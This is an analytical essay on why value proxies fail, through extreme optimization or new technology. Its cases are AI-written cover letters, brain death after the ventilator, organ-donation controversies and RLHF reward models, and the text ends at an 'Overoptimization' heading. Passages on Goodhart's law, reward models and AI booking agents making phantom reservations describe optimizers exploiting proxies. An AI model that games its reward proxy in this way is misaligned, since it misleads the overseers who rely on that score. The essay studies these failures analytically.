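# Extreme optimization and new technology as two causes of failure in value proxies

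## Two ways a stand-in for what we value can fail

A value proxy is a sign, rule, measure or learned score that someone uses in place of what they actually value. People need proxies because the things they care about, like a patient's health or a worker's ability, are hard to observe directly, whereas a blood test or a reference is easy to get. Each proxy has a familiar range, the situations in which people formed it and found that it worked. People can end up outside that range in two ways. A powerful decision-maker can search for extreme states that score well, or technology can create situations that nobody had in mind, no matter who is choosing or how hard they optimize. The distinction matters for questions as different as the definition of death and the settlement of space, because a remedy for one cause can be useless against the other.

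A tailored cover letter is an everyday value proxy. On Freelancer.com, a large online market for short jobs such as building a website, workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Tailoring a proposal to a particular job took time, so employers treated a well-tailored one as a sign of a good worker. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models spread, workers who put in more effort wrote better-tailored proposals, and effort predicted whether they would complete the job. Improving a proposal's tailoring by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26 did. Once language models were in wide use, how well a proposal was tailored no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

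In April 2023 the platform gave members on its higher-priced plans a button that generates a tailored letter. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed about 5.8 million applications from before and after the launch. The correlation between tailoring and employer callbacks fell by 51.8%. It fell even for letters workers wrote without the button, which employers could not tell apart from generated ones. Employers relied more on workers' records on the platform instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%.

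Letters became easier to write, which changed what they were evidence of, even though employers read them much as before and searched no harder. This is exogenous technological novelty, an unfamiliar situation that technology brings about whether or not the chooser seeks it.

The same proxy can fail without new technology. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how closely a letter's keywords matched those of the job post. If an employer in 2010 had trusted that score completely and could have searched every text anyone might write, the highest-scoring text would have been the job post itself, copied word for word. It would match perfectly but give no evidence of ability. This is an example of optimization-driven extremity, an unusual state that arises because a chooser selected it for its high score. Optimization pressure is how hard the chooser searches for the highest-scoring options.

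Restraint is any deliberate limit on how hard a chooser optimizes. The imaginary employer could have avoided the failure by reading only the fifty or so applications that an average job attracts and picking a good one. Restraint did not protect real employers in 2023, who were already choosing this way.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats optimization pressure as a single adjustable number, λ. At low λ, an agent stays close to the policies it would follow if it knew nothing about the goal, and at high λ it approaches full maximization of the proxy. The paper proves that, however little information about the true goal a proxy holds, some proxy with that much information beats the present level of performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that anyone can find it.

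These problems become more serious when the chooser is a steward, meaning an AI, or an institution using AI, that people entrust with steering civilization. A steward could search far harder than any employer. It would also be making choices while technology was changing quickly, so both causes might make the same proxies fail at once.

### Moral views in ordinary and extreme cases

On one influential view, moral principles are value proxies too. Scott Alexander (2018) argued in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, an essay first published on the blog Slate Star Codex, that rival moral systems agree in ordinary cases but diverge wildly in extreme ones. His argument starts from the statistical point that even when two things are strongly correlated, the most extreme case of one is rarely the most extreme case of the other. Lewis (2015) had illustrated this with basketball in *Why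 the tails come apart*. Height helps, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in the NBA.

Alexander applied the point to happiness. Scandinavian countries come out on top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. Each question is a decent test of happiness, and a millionaire with a loving family would surely score higher than a prisoner in chronic pain on all three. But children learn the word from clear cases like these, which don't settle which test it stands for. Two people can therefore have slightly different concepts of happiness for years and discover it only when someone asks them to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

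Morality, on this account, works the same way. Almost everyone has learned it from the same examples, such as that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, so almost any system that fits those examples will sound plausible. Alexander called the range of familiar cases Mediocristan and the extreme cases beyond it Extremistan, terms he borrowed from Nassim Taleb. In Extremistan, a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, ends up filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious moralist has everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compared moral systems to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a stretch of track before splitting toward opposite ends of the region, so that a passenger who has ridden only the shared stretch can't tell which line he was on.

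Alexander's essay describes two ways a stand-in for what we value can fail, extreme optimization and new technology, but does not separate them. A universe filled with drugged rats is an example of the first. To create it, someone must have a formula for well-being and the power to rearrange matter on a vast scale, and must keep going until nothing scores higher. (The worry that a formula with one ingredient missing could make such a future worthless is called value fragility.) Technology supplies the means, but this future also requires a determined optimizer.

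The essay's other example does not need such a character. Alexander wrote that utilitarianism works well enough as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it becomes easy, the theory splits into a version in which more people are always better and a version in which it is best to have none, and he found both awful. If anyone could create a digital mind (an AI or emulated human brain running on computer hardware) for the price of a lunch, a hospital ethics board that wasn't trying to maximize anything would still have to decide whether making one is a kindness and whether deleting one is a killing. Telling the board to optimize less hard would not help, because the old proxies depend on people being slow and expensive to make, which leaves the board no ordinary option to fall back on.

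A reader commenting on *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* took the second reading further and proposed that the title should say "Earth since 1800" instead of "Life". The reader argued that methadone, factory farming and direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres all depend on technology and modern economies, and all raise real moral questions that nobody faced a few centuries ago. Jesuits and Confucians could once meet in China and more or less agree on what a prudent man was like. The norms of a sixteenth-century Scottish barony no longer apply to the choices people have, though they have not become false.

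The reply is an assertion supported only by examples, and one of them, factory farming, also fits the extreme optimization explanation, since it results from producers pushing hard to cut the cost of meat. The general claim does have academic support. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher, 2023) lists six ways technology changes moral beliefs and practices, including adding options and making decisions easier or harder. Neither of those requires anyone to maximize a score. If the reader is right, the divergence that Alexander expected after some future leap in human power has already been under way for two centuries, without any steward.

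### Extremal Goodhart

Failure through optimization has an established theory. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four mechanisms behind it. In their set-up, a regulator wants states of the world *s* with a high goal value *G(s)* but can see only a metric *M(s)*, so it accepts every state whose metric reaches some threshold *c*. Raising *c* means more optimization pressure.

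Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest mechanism is regressional Goodhart, also called "tails come apart", where the metric equals the goal plus random noise. States with a very high *M* tend to have both a high *G* and high noise, so their *G* is lower than *M* suggests. Lewis's basketball players are an example. If the noise is well-behaved, these states still have a better *G* than average, but *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that how long this lasts as optimization pressure grows depends on how heavy the tail of the error is.

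Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for high proxy scores leads to states where the proxy's link with the goal no longer holds. It has two forms. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that fitted well enough where people had observed it. For example, someone fits a straight line to a curve whose bend is too slight to notice in the data, then selects for high values and reaches a region where the line is far from the curve. In a change in regime, the relationship was right for the observed region, but a different one holds elsewhere. Suppose the goal *G* equals *M + x* when the proxy *M* is at or below some boundary *a*, and *M + y* when it is above. If *y* is far below *x*, a chooser who crosses the boundary in pursuit of a higher *M* loses much more of *G* than the higher score adds.

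Alexander partly saw that his title named the wrong mechanism, regressional rather than extremal Goodhart. He noted that people with a great grip still have fairly strong arms, whereas from a religious point of view a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination, not the second-best outcome.

An example from Manheim and Garrabrant shows how similar the two causes can be. Instruments that measure wind can read too low when the wind exceeds the speeds they were designed for, which changes the relationship between measured speed and damage. A regulator who selects for high readings will encounter this error. Anyone measuring the wind in a hurricane will encounter the same error, even though nobody selected for high readings. Only the regulator's case is extremal Goodhart, because it results from selection.

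### Why the cause of a shift matters

Extreme optimization and new technology can both break the link between a proxy and what we value, so some researchers treat Goodhart failures as part of a broader problem called distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations a model learned from and those it later meets. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes optimizing against a learned reward as effectively causing such a shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly says that people give feedback on one set of responses, but the optimized system then produces different ones, for which that feedback barely constrains the score.

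This view has merit but is incomplete. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a proxy may already contain a large error among familiar options, which an optimizer can exploit by concentrating on those options without reaching new ones. Some errors are also harmless, since a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks the options correctly.

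Even where the view is right, it doesn't cover how to respond. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) illustrates the difference with hospitals. If the population ages, the patients a predictive model is used on will change, and this shift is exogenous because the model didn't cause it. If the hospital's system for sorting patients by urgency affects when people turn up, the shift is endogenous because the use of the system caused it. The hospital can address the endogenous shift by redesigning its sorting system, but it can't stop the population from ageing.

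Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both kinds of shift into one formula. At time *t*, a learner who deploys model *θ* faces the data

*Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ*

where *D(θ)* is how the population responds to the model, *Pₜ* is whatever the outside world is doing, and *αₜ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the outside part. They then asked how well a learner does by simply retraining on the latest data. When nearly all the shift comes from outside, retraining works however strongly people would react to the model, but its accumulated losses grow with the distance the target moves. When nearly all of it is the learner's own doing, the target holds still, and the guarantee requires that the population's response not be too strong. Outside change makes a target harder to track; feedback from one's own actions can make it harder to optimize.

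Their endogenous shift is a population reacting to a model, whereas an optimizer searches for extreme states. In both cases, though, the chooser could have acted differently. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives direct evidence that restraint helps in such cases. It calls a proxy good relative to a base policy, an ordinary pattern of behaviour, if the proxy correlates with the true goal in the situations that this behaviour leads to. In a traffic simulator, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes under ordinary human driving. Training autonomous cars to maximize average speed broke the correlation and left commuters worse off than before. With a penalty for departing from the base policy, the cars improved on ordinary driving. But the roads in the simulator stayed the same throughout. Staying close to familiar behaviour is a good rule as long as that behaviour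 still has its familiar results, and exogenous novelty changes those results.

Some novelty fits neither description. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine rival AI booking agents that learn to make phantom reservations. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and eventually they turn diners away while tables sit empty. The agents helped cause this outcome, though no single agent chose it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder an optimizer exploits a regularity, the faster others adapt and destroy it. Restraint should help somewhat, because it gives others less to adapt to. The cover letter example is partly like this too, since workers had a reason to press the button only because employers rewarded tailoring.

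### The four-way comparison

Comparing a proxy's error in the familiar world and the changed world, under both weak and strong optimization, helps separate the two causes. Error here means the value people lose by relying on the proxy. The numbers below are invented.

| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar world | 1 | 10 |
| Changed world | 8 | 40 |

Novelty raises the error from 1 to 8 under weak optimization, adding 7. Strong optimization raises it from 1 to 10 in the familiar world, adding 9. If the two effects were additive, the error in the last cell would be 1 + 7 + 9 = 17, but it is 40. The remaining 23 is the interaction, the extra error that appears only when strong optimization and novelty occur together. For instance, a new technology might make available a large region of states where the proxy is badly wrong, which a strong optimizer would seek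 out but a weak one would seldom reach.

The size of the interaction depends on measuring the increase in error as a difference rather than a ratio. Strong optimization multiplies the error by ten in the familiar world but only by five in the changed one, so ratios make it look less dangerous after the change. Differences are the better measure if the units are something people lose, such as lives or years of health.

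In the changed world, restraint reduces the error from 40 to 8. This reduction of 32 is far more than the 9 it would have removed in the familiar world, so a steward has more reason to hold back after the change than before. But the remaining 8 is eight times the error people were used to, and more restraint of this kind won't reduce it. Someone has to find a better proxy, as the employers did when they turned to work records.

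Which cause appears to dominate depends on the order in which the two are added to a familiar world under weak optimization. If new technology comes first, it adds 7, and strong optimization then adds 32. If strong optimization comes first, it adds 9, and new technology then adds 30. The total increase is 39 either way, but optimization accounts for 82% of it in the first case and 23% in the second. Splitting the interaction equally would give optimization 20.5 and new technology 18.5, but this is a bookkeeping convention that adds no information about the world.

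A car that leaves an icy road at high speed presents the same difficulty. Removing either the ice or the speed would have kept it on the road, so we can't say which one really caused the crash. If the interaction had been zero, the order would not have mattered, and optimization would have come out slightly ahead, 9 to 7. With an interaction of 23, undoing the technology reduces the error by 30 and restraining optimization reduces it by 32. These figures can't be shares of the blame, because they add up to more than the whole error. They can still guide action by showing how much each remedy would help, even when only one is available, as for a driver who can slow down but can't melt the ice.

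## The definition of death after the mechanical ventilator

Until the middle of the twentieth century, people told the dead from the living mainly by heartbeat and breathing. Both signs were reliable because the heart, lungs and brain depend on one another. The brainstem drives breathing, breathing supplies the heart with oxygen, and the heart supplies the brain with blood. If one of these organs failed permanently, the others failed within minutes, so a doctor who checked the pulse was in effect checking the brain as well.

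The mechanical ventilator, developed in the early 1950s, broke this loop by pumping air into the lungs of patients who could not breathe. The heart has its own pacemaker and keeps beating as long as it gets oxygen and the body keeps the blood's chemistry within limits. Suppose a head injury makes the brain swell. Pressure inside the skull rises and less blood gets in, so more cells die and swell, until no blood gets in at all. The patient stops breathing, and without a ventilator the heart soon stops too. A ventilator could keep the heart beating, which left doctors with a warm patient who had a steady pulse but whose brain had irreversibly failed.

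Doctors used ventilators in the hope that people would recover, and many did. The patients who never would were an unintended result. There would have been such patients even if doctors had no targets to meet and no wish to maximize anything. In the four-way comparison, the ventilator raised the proxy's error while optimization stayed weak, which makes it one of the purest historical cases of exogenous technological novelty.

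### From confusion to a legal standard

Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, describe more than a decade of confusion. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of comatose patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he answered that defining death was a job for doctors, and for anaesthesiologists in particular. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his statement, one reporting that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep a patient alive and the other that they could withdraw artificial support. A 1966 symposium on transplantation ended without agreement on whether to redefine death.

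In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher, published a set of tests that quickly became authoritative. Patients met them if they did not respond even to intense pain, made no movements, did not breathe during three minutes off the ventilator and had no reflexes. A flat electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, confirmed the result. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out very low body temperature and sedatives, since either can make a working brain look dead.

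These tests were a medical proposal without legal force. Kansas wrote brain death into law in 1970, and other states followed with different wordings. In 1980 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states to adopt, produced the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, a person is dead when either circulatory and respiratory functions or all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly stopped. Every US state and most countries with advanced intensive care now recognize brain death in some form, though the details differ. British doctors, for instance, test only for failure of the brainstem.

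The model law kept the old signs and added a second test for patients whose heartbeat was no longer a reliable sign of life. Adding a test is a simple way to repair a proxy when people can tell which situation they are in, and doctors can easily tell when a patient is on a ventilator.

### The dispute over integrated functioning

Doctors still needed a reason to think that the new rule tracked death. A US presidential commission gave the standard one in 1981. It said that death is the point at which an organism stops functioning as an integrated whole, and that the brain does the integrating. On this view, once the brain has stopped working, the ventilator hides the fact that the body is only a collection of organs. A defender of the view, quoted in *Death, unity, and the brain* (2019), wrote that without the brain "the body loses its form, so to speak".

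*The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* (2021) reports that Julius Korein, one of the commission's main medical consultants, predicted in 1978 that the heart would inevitably stop whatever doctors did, most often within 48 hours. Hospitals seldom test this prediction, because after the diagnosis they nearly always withdraw support or the patient becomes an organ donor. But some bodies have lasted far longer when support continued. Doctors have supported at least 30 brain-dead pregnant women, for up to 107 days, so that a fetus could develop, and one boy's body survived for 20 years.

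Critics add that a ventilator only moves air and can't produce a heartbeat in a corpse. In a brain-dead patient, the kidneys, liver, glands and bone marrow still work together to regulate the blood, and the body can heal wounds and fight infection. The neurologist Alan Shewmon used this reasoning to develop two criteria for integration, which *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* (2023) sets out. First, an integrated organism must have at least one property that arises from the interaction of its parts and belongs only to the whole. Second, a body that needs less technological help than a similar body that is clearly alive must be at least as well integrated. Some brain-dead patients need little beyond a ventilator and a feeding tube, while many patients who are plainly alive need much more. *The ethics of donation and transplantation* (2007) concludes that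 if death is the loss of integration, a patient whom intensive care can sustain indefinitely is not dead.

*Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* (2018) recounts how the President's Council on Bioethics conceded in 2008 that some integrated functioning continues after brain death. The council kept the criterion but gave a new reason for it. On its new account, a living organism does "vital work", meaning that it is open to its surroundings, acts on them to get what it needs and has a drive to do so. The change suggests that people were more committed to the criterion than to any account of what it measured, though it does not show that the criterion was wrong.

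Another defence replaces the biological argument with the claim that the person has died because consciousness will never return. This is simpler, but it would also count permanently unconscious patients who breathe unaided as dead, which most people don't want. *A survey of American neurologists about brain death* (2012) points out that no society has accepted that these patients are dead.

The case of Jahi McMath brought the dispute into court. In December 2013 doctors in Oakland, California, declared the 13-year-old brain-dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family rejected the diagnosis and moved her to New Jersey, where the law does not let doctors declare brain death over a patient's religious objection. She was legally dead in one state and alive in another. She grew and went through puberty on a ventilator, and died in June 2018, more than four years after the date on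 her California death certificate. Shewmon studied family videos in which she seemed to move on request and came to believe she was no longer brain-dead. If he was right, either the tests were wrong or a condition doctors call irreversible had partly reversed. If he was wrong, a brain-dead body had gone through puberty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was a collection of unconnected organs. No full formal re-examination settled the matter.

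The model law requires the loss of *all* functions of the entire brain, yet patients who meet the standard tests for brain death often still regulate the salt in their blood through the hypothalamus, which gets part of its blood supply from outside the brain's protective membrane. The Uniform Law Commission tried to revise the law but suspended the effort in 2023 because the participants could not agree.

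Part of the trouble is that "dead" was always a proxy for several things. It meant that the organism had stopped, that the person would not come back, that doctors could stop treatment, that the family could bury the body and (later) that surgeons could take organs. While these all became true within minutes of each other, nobody had to say which one mattered. After the ventilator, some could be true without the others. They had separated like the train lines in Alexander's essay, although the cause was new technology rather than a powerful optimizer.

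### Moral uncertainty and new concepts

Earlier theorists explained such episodes by saying that technology upsets moral routines, people argue, and new routines form. Nickel and colleagues find this inadequate because routines can change without much turmoil, and turmoil can break out over a technology that nobody has yet used. In their view, a change is disruptive because of *moral uncertainty*, when people do not know which values apply to their situation or how to apply them. They call the search for new values and concepts that would resolve this uncertainty *moral inquiry*.

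"Dead" describes a body and also determines how others may treat it, so a doctor in the 1950s who was unsure whether a patient was dead was unsure about the ethics too. Philosophers usually mean something narrower by moral uncertainty, such as not knowing which moral theory is correct, or not knowing what to do once all the facts are known, but neither describes this case. Nickel and colleagues found no reference to moral theories in the debate over brain death, and the facts could not all be known, because whether the patient was dead was itself part of the question.

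They compare the ventilator with two other technologies. The home pregnancy test of the late 1970s let women learn they were pregnant before a doctor did. Many users welcomed this, but some practitioners thought the tests were dangerous in untrained hands, and in 1976 one called for a law to limit their use. Buying a test carried a stigma, and many women went to another town to do it. The contraceptive pill, which US regulators approved in 1960, troubled people for different reasons. Students wondered what they thought of casual sex, and university staff wondered whether campus clinics should supply the pill. Some physicians asked whether something people took for social reasons counted as medicine. Black women had reason to distrust birth control programmes after a history of coercion, but they also had to resist black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children.

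Nickel and colleagues use the term *differential disruption* when a technology raises different moral questions for different people, depending on who controls it, who can use it and where they stand in society. With the ventilator, clinicians faced the uncertainty first, since an unconscious patient could not ask for the machine or refuse it. The three cases illustrate the idea well but can't test it, because the researchers picked technologies that others had already called revolutionary.

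Their contrast between emissions cheating and the ventilator helps separate the two causes of proxy failure. Carmakers have repeatedly used software to evade emissions tests, and this caused indignation but little moral uncertainty, because everyone knew what the tests were for and that the companies had cheated. The tests failed through optimization, since the companies sought a good score by means that broke its link with clean air. The ventilator, a new technology, left people perplexed, with nobody to be angry at. Whether people are angry or perplexed is a reasonable first clue to why a proxy failed, but not proof.

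Brain death also raises the question of whether a new concept can restore the guidance an old one has lost. In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) argue that technologies affect morality largely through concepts. The ventilator created a new physical state, but new norms about switching off machines and removing organs took hold only once people classed that state as "brain death". Concepts can also slow moral change, as when people insist that only humans can be "moral agents", however capable robots become.

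The new concept of death worked as guidance for intensive care doctors, who have had a protocol for over half a century. Nickel and colleagues observe that moral uncertainty tends to appear some years after a technology arrives and eventually fades from the record, even where public controversy continues. But doctors had this guidance before anyone had a stable account of why it was right, and the concept gave no guidance to McMath's family, who did not share it.

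### The need for organs

Organ transplantation gave people a reason to care how death was defined. Under the dead donor rule, surgeons may take vital organs only from people who have died. A brain-dead patient on a ventilator is an ideal donor because the beating heart keeps blood flowing to the organs. Surgeons performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and the first human heart transplant in December 1967, shortly before the Harvard committee began work.

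The committee did discuss organs. Joseph Murray, who had performed that first kidney transplant, was a member. Nickel and colleagues report that some members wanted criteria that would not hold back transplantation, though the committee avoided presenting this as its motive. Robert Ebert, the dean of the medical school, objected to a draft because it suggested that the committee wished to redefine death to obtain organs. The published report gave two reasons for new criteria. One was the burden that hopeless comas placed on patients, families and hospitals. The other was that obsolete criteria could lead to controversy in obtaining organs, which was close to the wording Ebert had proposed.

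This is good evidence of a motive but weak evidence that the motive lowered the standard. The tests were demanding, and a 24-hour wait does not help a transplant surgeon. Fisher's patients had also puzzled him twelve years before anyone transplanted a human heart, so the need for organs did not create the problem.

The need for organs may have influenced the choice of solution. The committee could have said that doctors may switch off the ventilator of a patient who will never wake, without calling the patient dead. Hospitals do this routinely today. It would have eased the burden on families and wards, but only a new definition of death could also let surgeons take organs from a patient whose heart was still beating without breaking the dead donor rule. There was also an argument for redefinition that had nothing to do with organs, since doctors in 1968 had reason to fear that switching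 off a living patient's ventilator was homicide. Japan later linked the definition to donation explicitly, in a 1997 law that treated brain-dead patients as dead only if they had agreed in writing to donate.

Clearer signs of pressure come from Kentucky, but they concern donation after circulatory death, in which the patient is not brain-dead. Doctors judge that recovery is hopeless, the family agrees to withdraw life support, and surgeons wait for the heart to stop. The family of TJ Hoover, who had taken an overdose, agreed to donation in 2021. LEX 18's *U.S. Health Secretary RFK Jr. decertifies Kentucky organ donation group* (2026) reports his sister's account that he thrashed, cried and grabbed the doctor's hands during the preparations, and that a hospital doctor refused to withdraw life support. He recovered, with lasting neurological injuries.

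HRSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees organ transplantation, then reviewed 351 cases in which the regional procurement organization had attempted a donation but no surgeon had taken organs.

| HRSA's findings | Cases | Share of 351 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning features of any kind | 103 | 29.3% |
| Neurological condition unsuited to this kind of donation (part of the 103) | 73 | 20.8% |
| No time of death on record | at least 28 | 8.0% |

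HRSA took the missing times of death to mean that those patients might have left hospital alive. In a July 2025 press release, its parent department, HHS, described these 28 patients more dramatically, saying they may not have been dead when procurement began. But every patient on this route is alive when preparations begin, so this wording makes the ordinary procedure sound scandalous. HRSA looked only at attempts that had ended without organs, so the 29.3% is not an error rate for donors in general. A parallel review by the national transplant network found no major concerns, though its reviewers did not finish 47 of the cases.

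The failure in these cases was in the forecast that a patient would not recover, not in the sign of death itself, since no surgeon took organs from any of the 351. HRSA noted that doctors must rule out the effects of drugs before they diagnose brain death, as the Harvard committee had insisted, but that no such standard existed for donation after circulatory death, the older route. In 20 cases, staff failed to recognize high neurological function in an intoxicated patient.

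HRSA's letter describes staff pre-empting medical teams' concerns and approaching relatives they believed were under the influence of drugs. Senator Grassley's office cited press reports that employees had pushed hospital staff to proceed despite signs of recovery. Federal performance metrics are a plausible incentive for this conduct. They measure rates of donation and transplantation, and AOPO, the procurement organizations' association, notes that they determine whether its members keep their certification. But HRSA's letter does not trace the Kentucky conduct to the metrics, and poor training would explain some of it, since employees were reportedly unaware that sedatives could mask a patient's condition. If the metrics did play a part, this was optimization among familiar patients, with no exotic state involved. The public outrage fits this reading, since people could easily tell that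 a man grabbing his doctor's hands was alive.

A newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), combines optimization pressure with new technology. Doctors wait for the donor's circulation to stop, declare death, and minutes later use a pump to restore blood flow to the organs. They block the vessels to the head so that the brain does not revive. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) quotes the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross, who objects that death by circulatory criteria means that nobody will try to restart the circulation, and that NRP restarts it. Raymond Lynch of HRSA replies that the procedure is ethical, and safe if teams do it properly.

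Surgeons have seen signs of life in some donors when blood reached the brain. *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, a letter to members of the national transplant network from its board president, John Magee, advised teams to cut and drain the vessels to the head as well as close them, and never to give paralysing drugs, which could hide a returning effort to breathe. The first national policy, due to take effect on 6 December 2026, includes similar measures. Under these rules, the surgical team must act to keep the sign of death valid as well as check for it. The ventilator separated heartbeat from death by accident, whereas the unfamiliar situation with NRP exists only because doctors were pursuing a goal, more and better organs.

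### What restraint could have prevented

Doctors could not have avoided the question the ventilator raised by optimizing less. They could have avoided it by refusing to use the machine, but that would have meant giving up a technology, and the patients it saved would have died. They could also have kept the old rule that anyone with a heartbeat is alive, but the ventilator had changed the results of following it. The rule would have been cautious in one respect, since no one with a beating heart would have been declared dead, but it would also have left families waiting at bedsides for months or years and ruled out most heart transplants.

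Restraint is more useful in Kentucky. According to WVXU's *Tri-State organ donation group accused of ‘safety failures’ to be shut down* (2026), a new state law requires staff to stop an organ recovery if they suspect a change in the donor's neurological condition, see any indication of life or are uncertain. Medical staff, transplant personnel or the patient's spouse can ask for a pause. A briefing paper from the national transplant network, OPTN, set out similar pauses for the whole country, along with repeated neurological checks, and HRSA's *OPTN Board Approves Policy Changes for Donation after Circulatory Death* reports that the board has adopted new protections. Such rules work because the people in the room can usually recognize the error once they are free to stop and look. They would not have helped Fisher, because he could not have learned whether his patient was dead by pausing,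 however long he waited.

Pauses can also lead to deaths if they stop too many legitimate donations, because more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ and about 12 die each day. In August 2026 HHS began to decertify the Kentucky organization, Network for Hope. Its chief executive, Barry Massa, said that it would appeal, and that donations had fallen for the first time in 14 years under federal oversight. Massa has an interest in saying so, and public alarm about the Hoover case could have reduced donations by itself.

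Surgeons could entirely remove the problem NRP creates by no longer restarting the circulation of people they have just declared dead. The circulatory criterion would then be as reliable as before, but fewer organs would be available to patients who need them.

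## Reward models in language-model training

In intensive care, it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed, because nobody can rerun history with ventilators but without organ transplants. Language-model training comes closer to a controlled experiment. Developers want a model to give good answers, but people can't judge every answer it writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Its score is a value proxy learned from examples.

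The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. The reward model learns to give each prompt and response a joint score *R* that fits these choices. Developers usually assume that the probability of someone preferring response *a* to response *b*, given prompt *p*, is

*σ(R(p, a) − R(p, b))*, where *σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)*

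Two responses with equal scores therefore have an even chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. The developers then train the language model, which researchers call the policy, to give responses that earn higher scores.

A reward model's familiar range consists of the prompts people labelled and the kind of responses the policy was writing at the time. Users supply the prompts, and they may start asking about a new drug, or in a new language, whether or not anyone is optimizing. The responses come from the policy, which training pushes towards the ones that score highest. An experimenter can change either input while holding the other fixed. This doesn't perfectly separate the effects of optimization from those of new technology, because a new kind of language model can also produce unfamiliar responses.

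Learned judges are still widely used, though their form has changed. Developers can often check a final answer or run a test for mathematics and code, but most other tasks have no such check. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes recent practice at Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own responses against written criteria during training, while Kimi K3's judge writes the criteria and ranks candidate responses in a tournament. Neither developer reports whether its judge's confidence matches its accuracy.

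### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison of a reward model's two inputs, the prompt and the response, in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used an openly available reward model that judged summaries. Each prompt was a text, the responses were two summaries of it, and people had already said which summary they preferred. To create unfamiliar inputs, they machine-translated the English prompts, summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

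| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Accuracy is how often the reward model gave the higher score to the summary people preferred, so random guessing would score 50%. Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. Translating both lowered it by 7.9, slightly less than the sum of the separate drops, so combining the two shifts did not amplify their effects.

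LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to control how strange the text became. Lightly scrambling the responses reduced accuracy more than confidence, while heavily scrambling them reduced confidence to match. The reward model was therefore most overconfident on text that was slightly unfamiliar but still looked fairly normal. Scrambling the prompts did little harm, even when nothing of the original prompt remained.

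Part of the reason is that both summaries share a prompt, so any error that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, while an error that depends on the response does not. The model may also have scored summaries largely on how well they read, with little regard to the text they summarized. In that case, its robustness to strange prompts would not be evidence that it scored summaries well.

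Translation software and random edits produced the unfamiliar responses, and no optimizer selected them for their high scores, so all four rows of the table belong under weak optimization. The experiment therefore does not compare the two causes of failure. An optimizer would search for strange responses that the model overrates, which random edits would rarely produce. Machine translation may also have blurred the difference between good and bad summaries, so some of the lost 6.6 points could reflect a harder task rather than worse judgment by the model.

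Later work suggests that there is no general ranking of shifts. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which derive the score from the probabilities a language model assigns to a response. The implicit models performed worse than ordinary ones when the wording changed, but as well or better when the subject changed. Tests that move a reward model from one dataset to another are even harder to interpret. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports such tests and acknowledges that the prompts, responses and labelling rules all changed together, so the drop in performance could not be traced to any one of them.

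A system that uses a reward model to choose responses could at least be more cautious with unfamiliar inputs if it could detect them. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect such inputs from the reward model's scores. Given one familiar example and one with a translated response, their method would identify the translated one about 73% of the time. With translated prompts, it would do so about 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the method is only a weak detector of unfamiliar inputs.

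### Overoptimization

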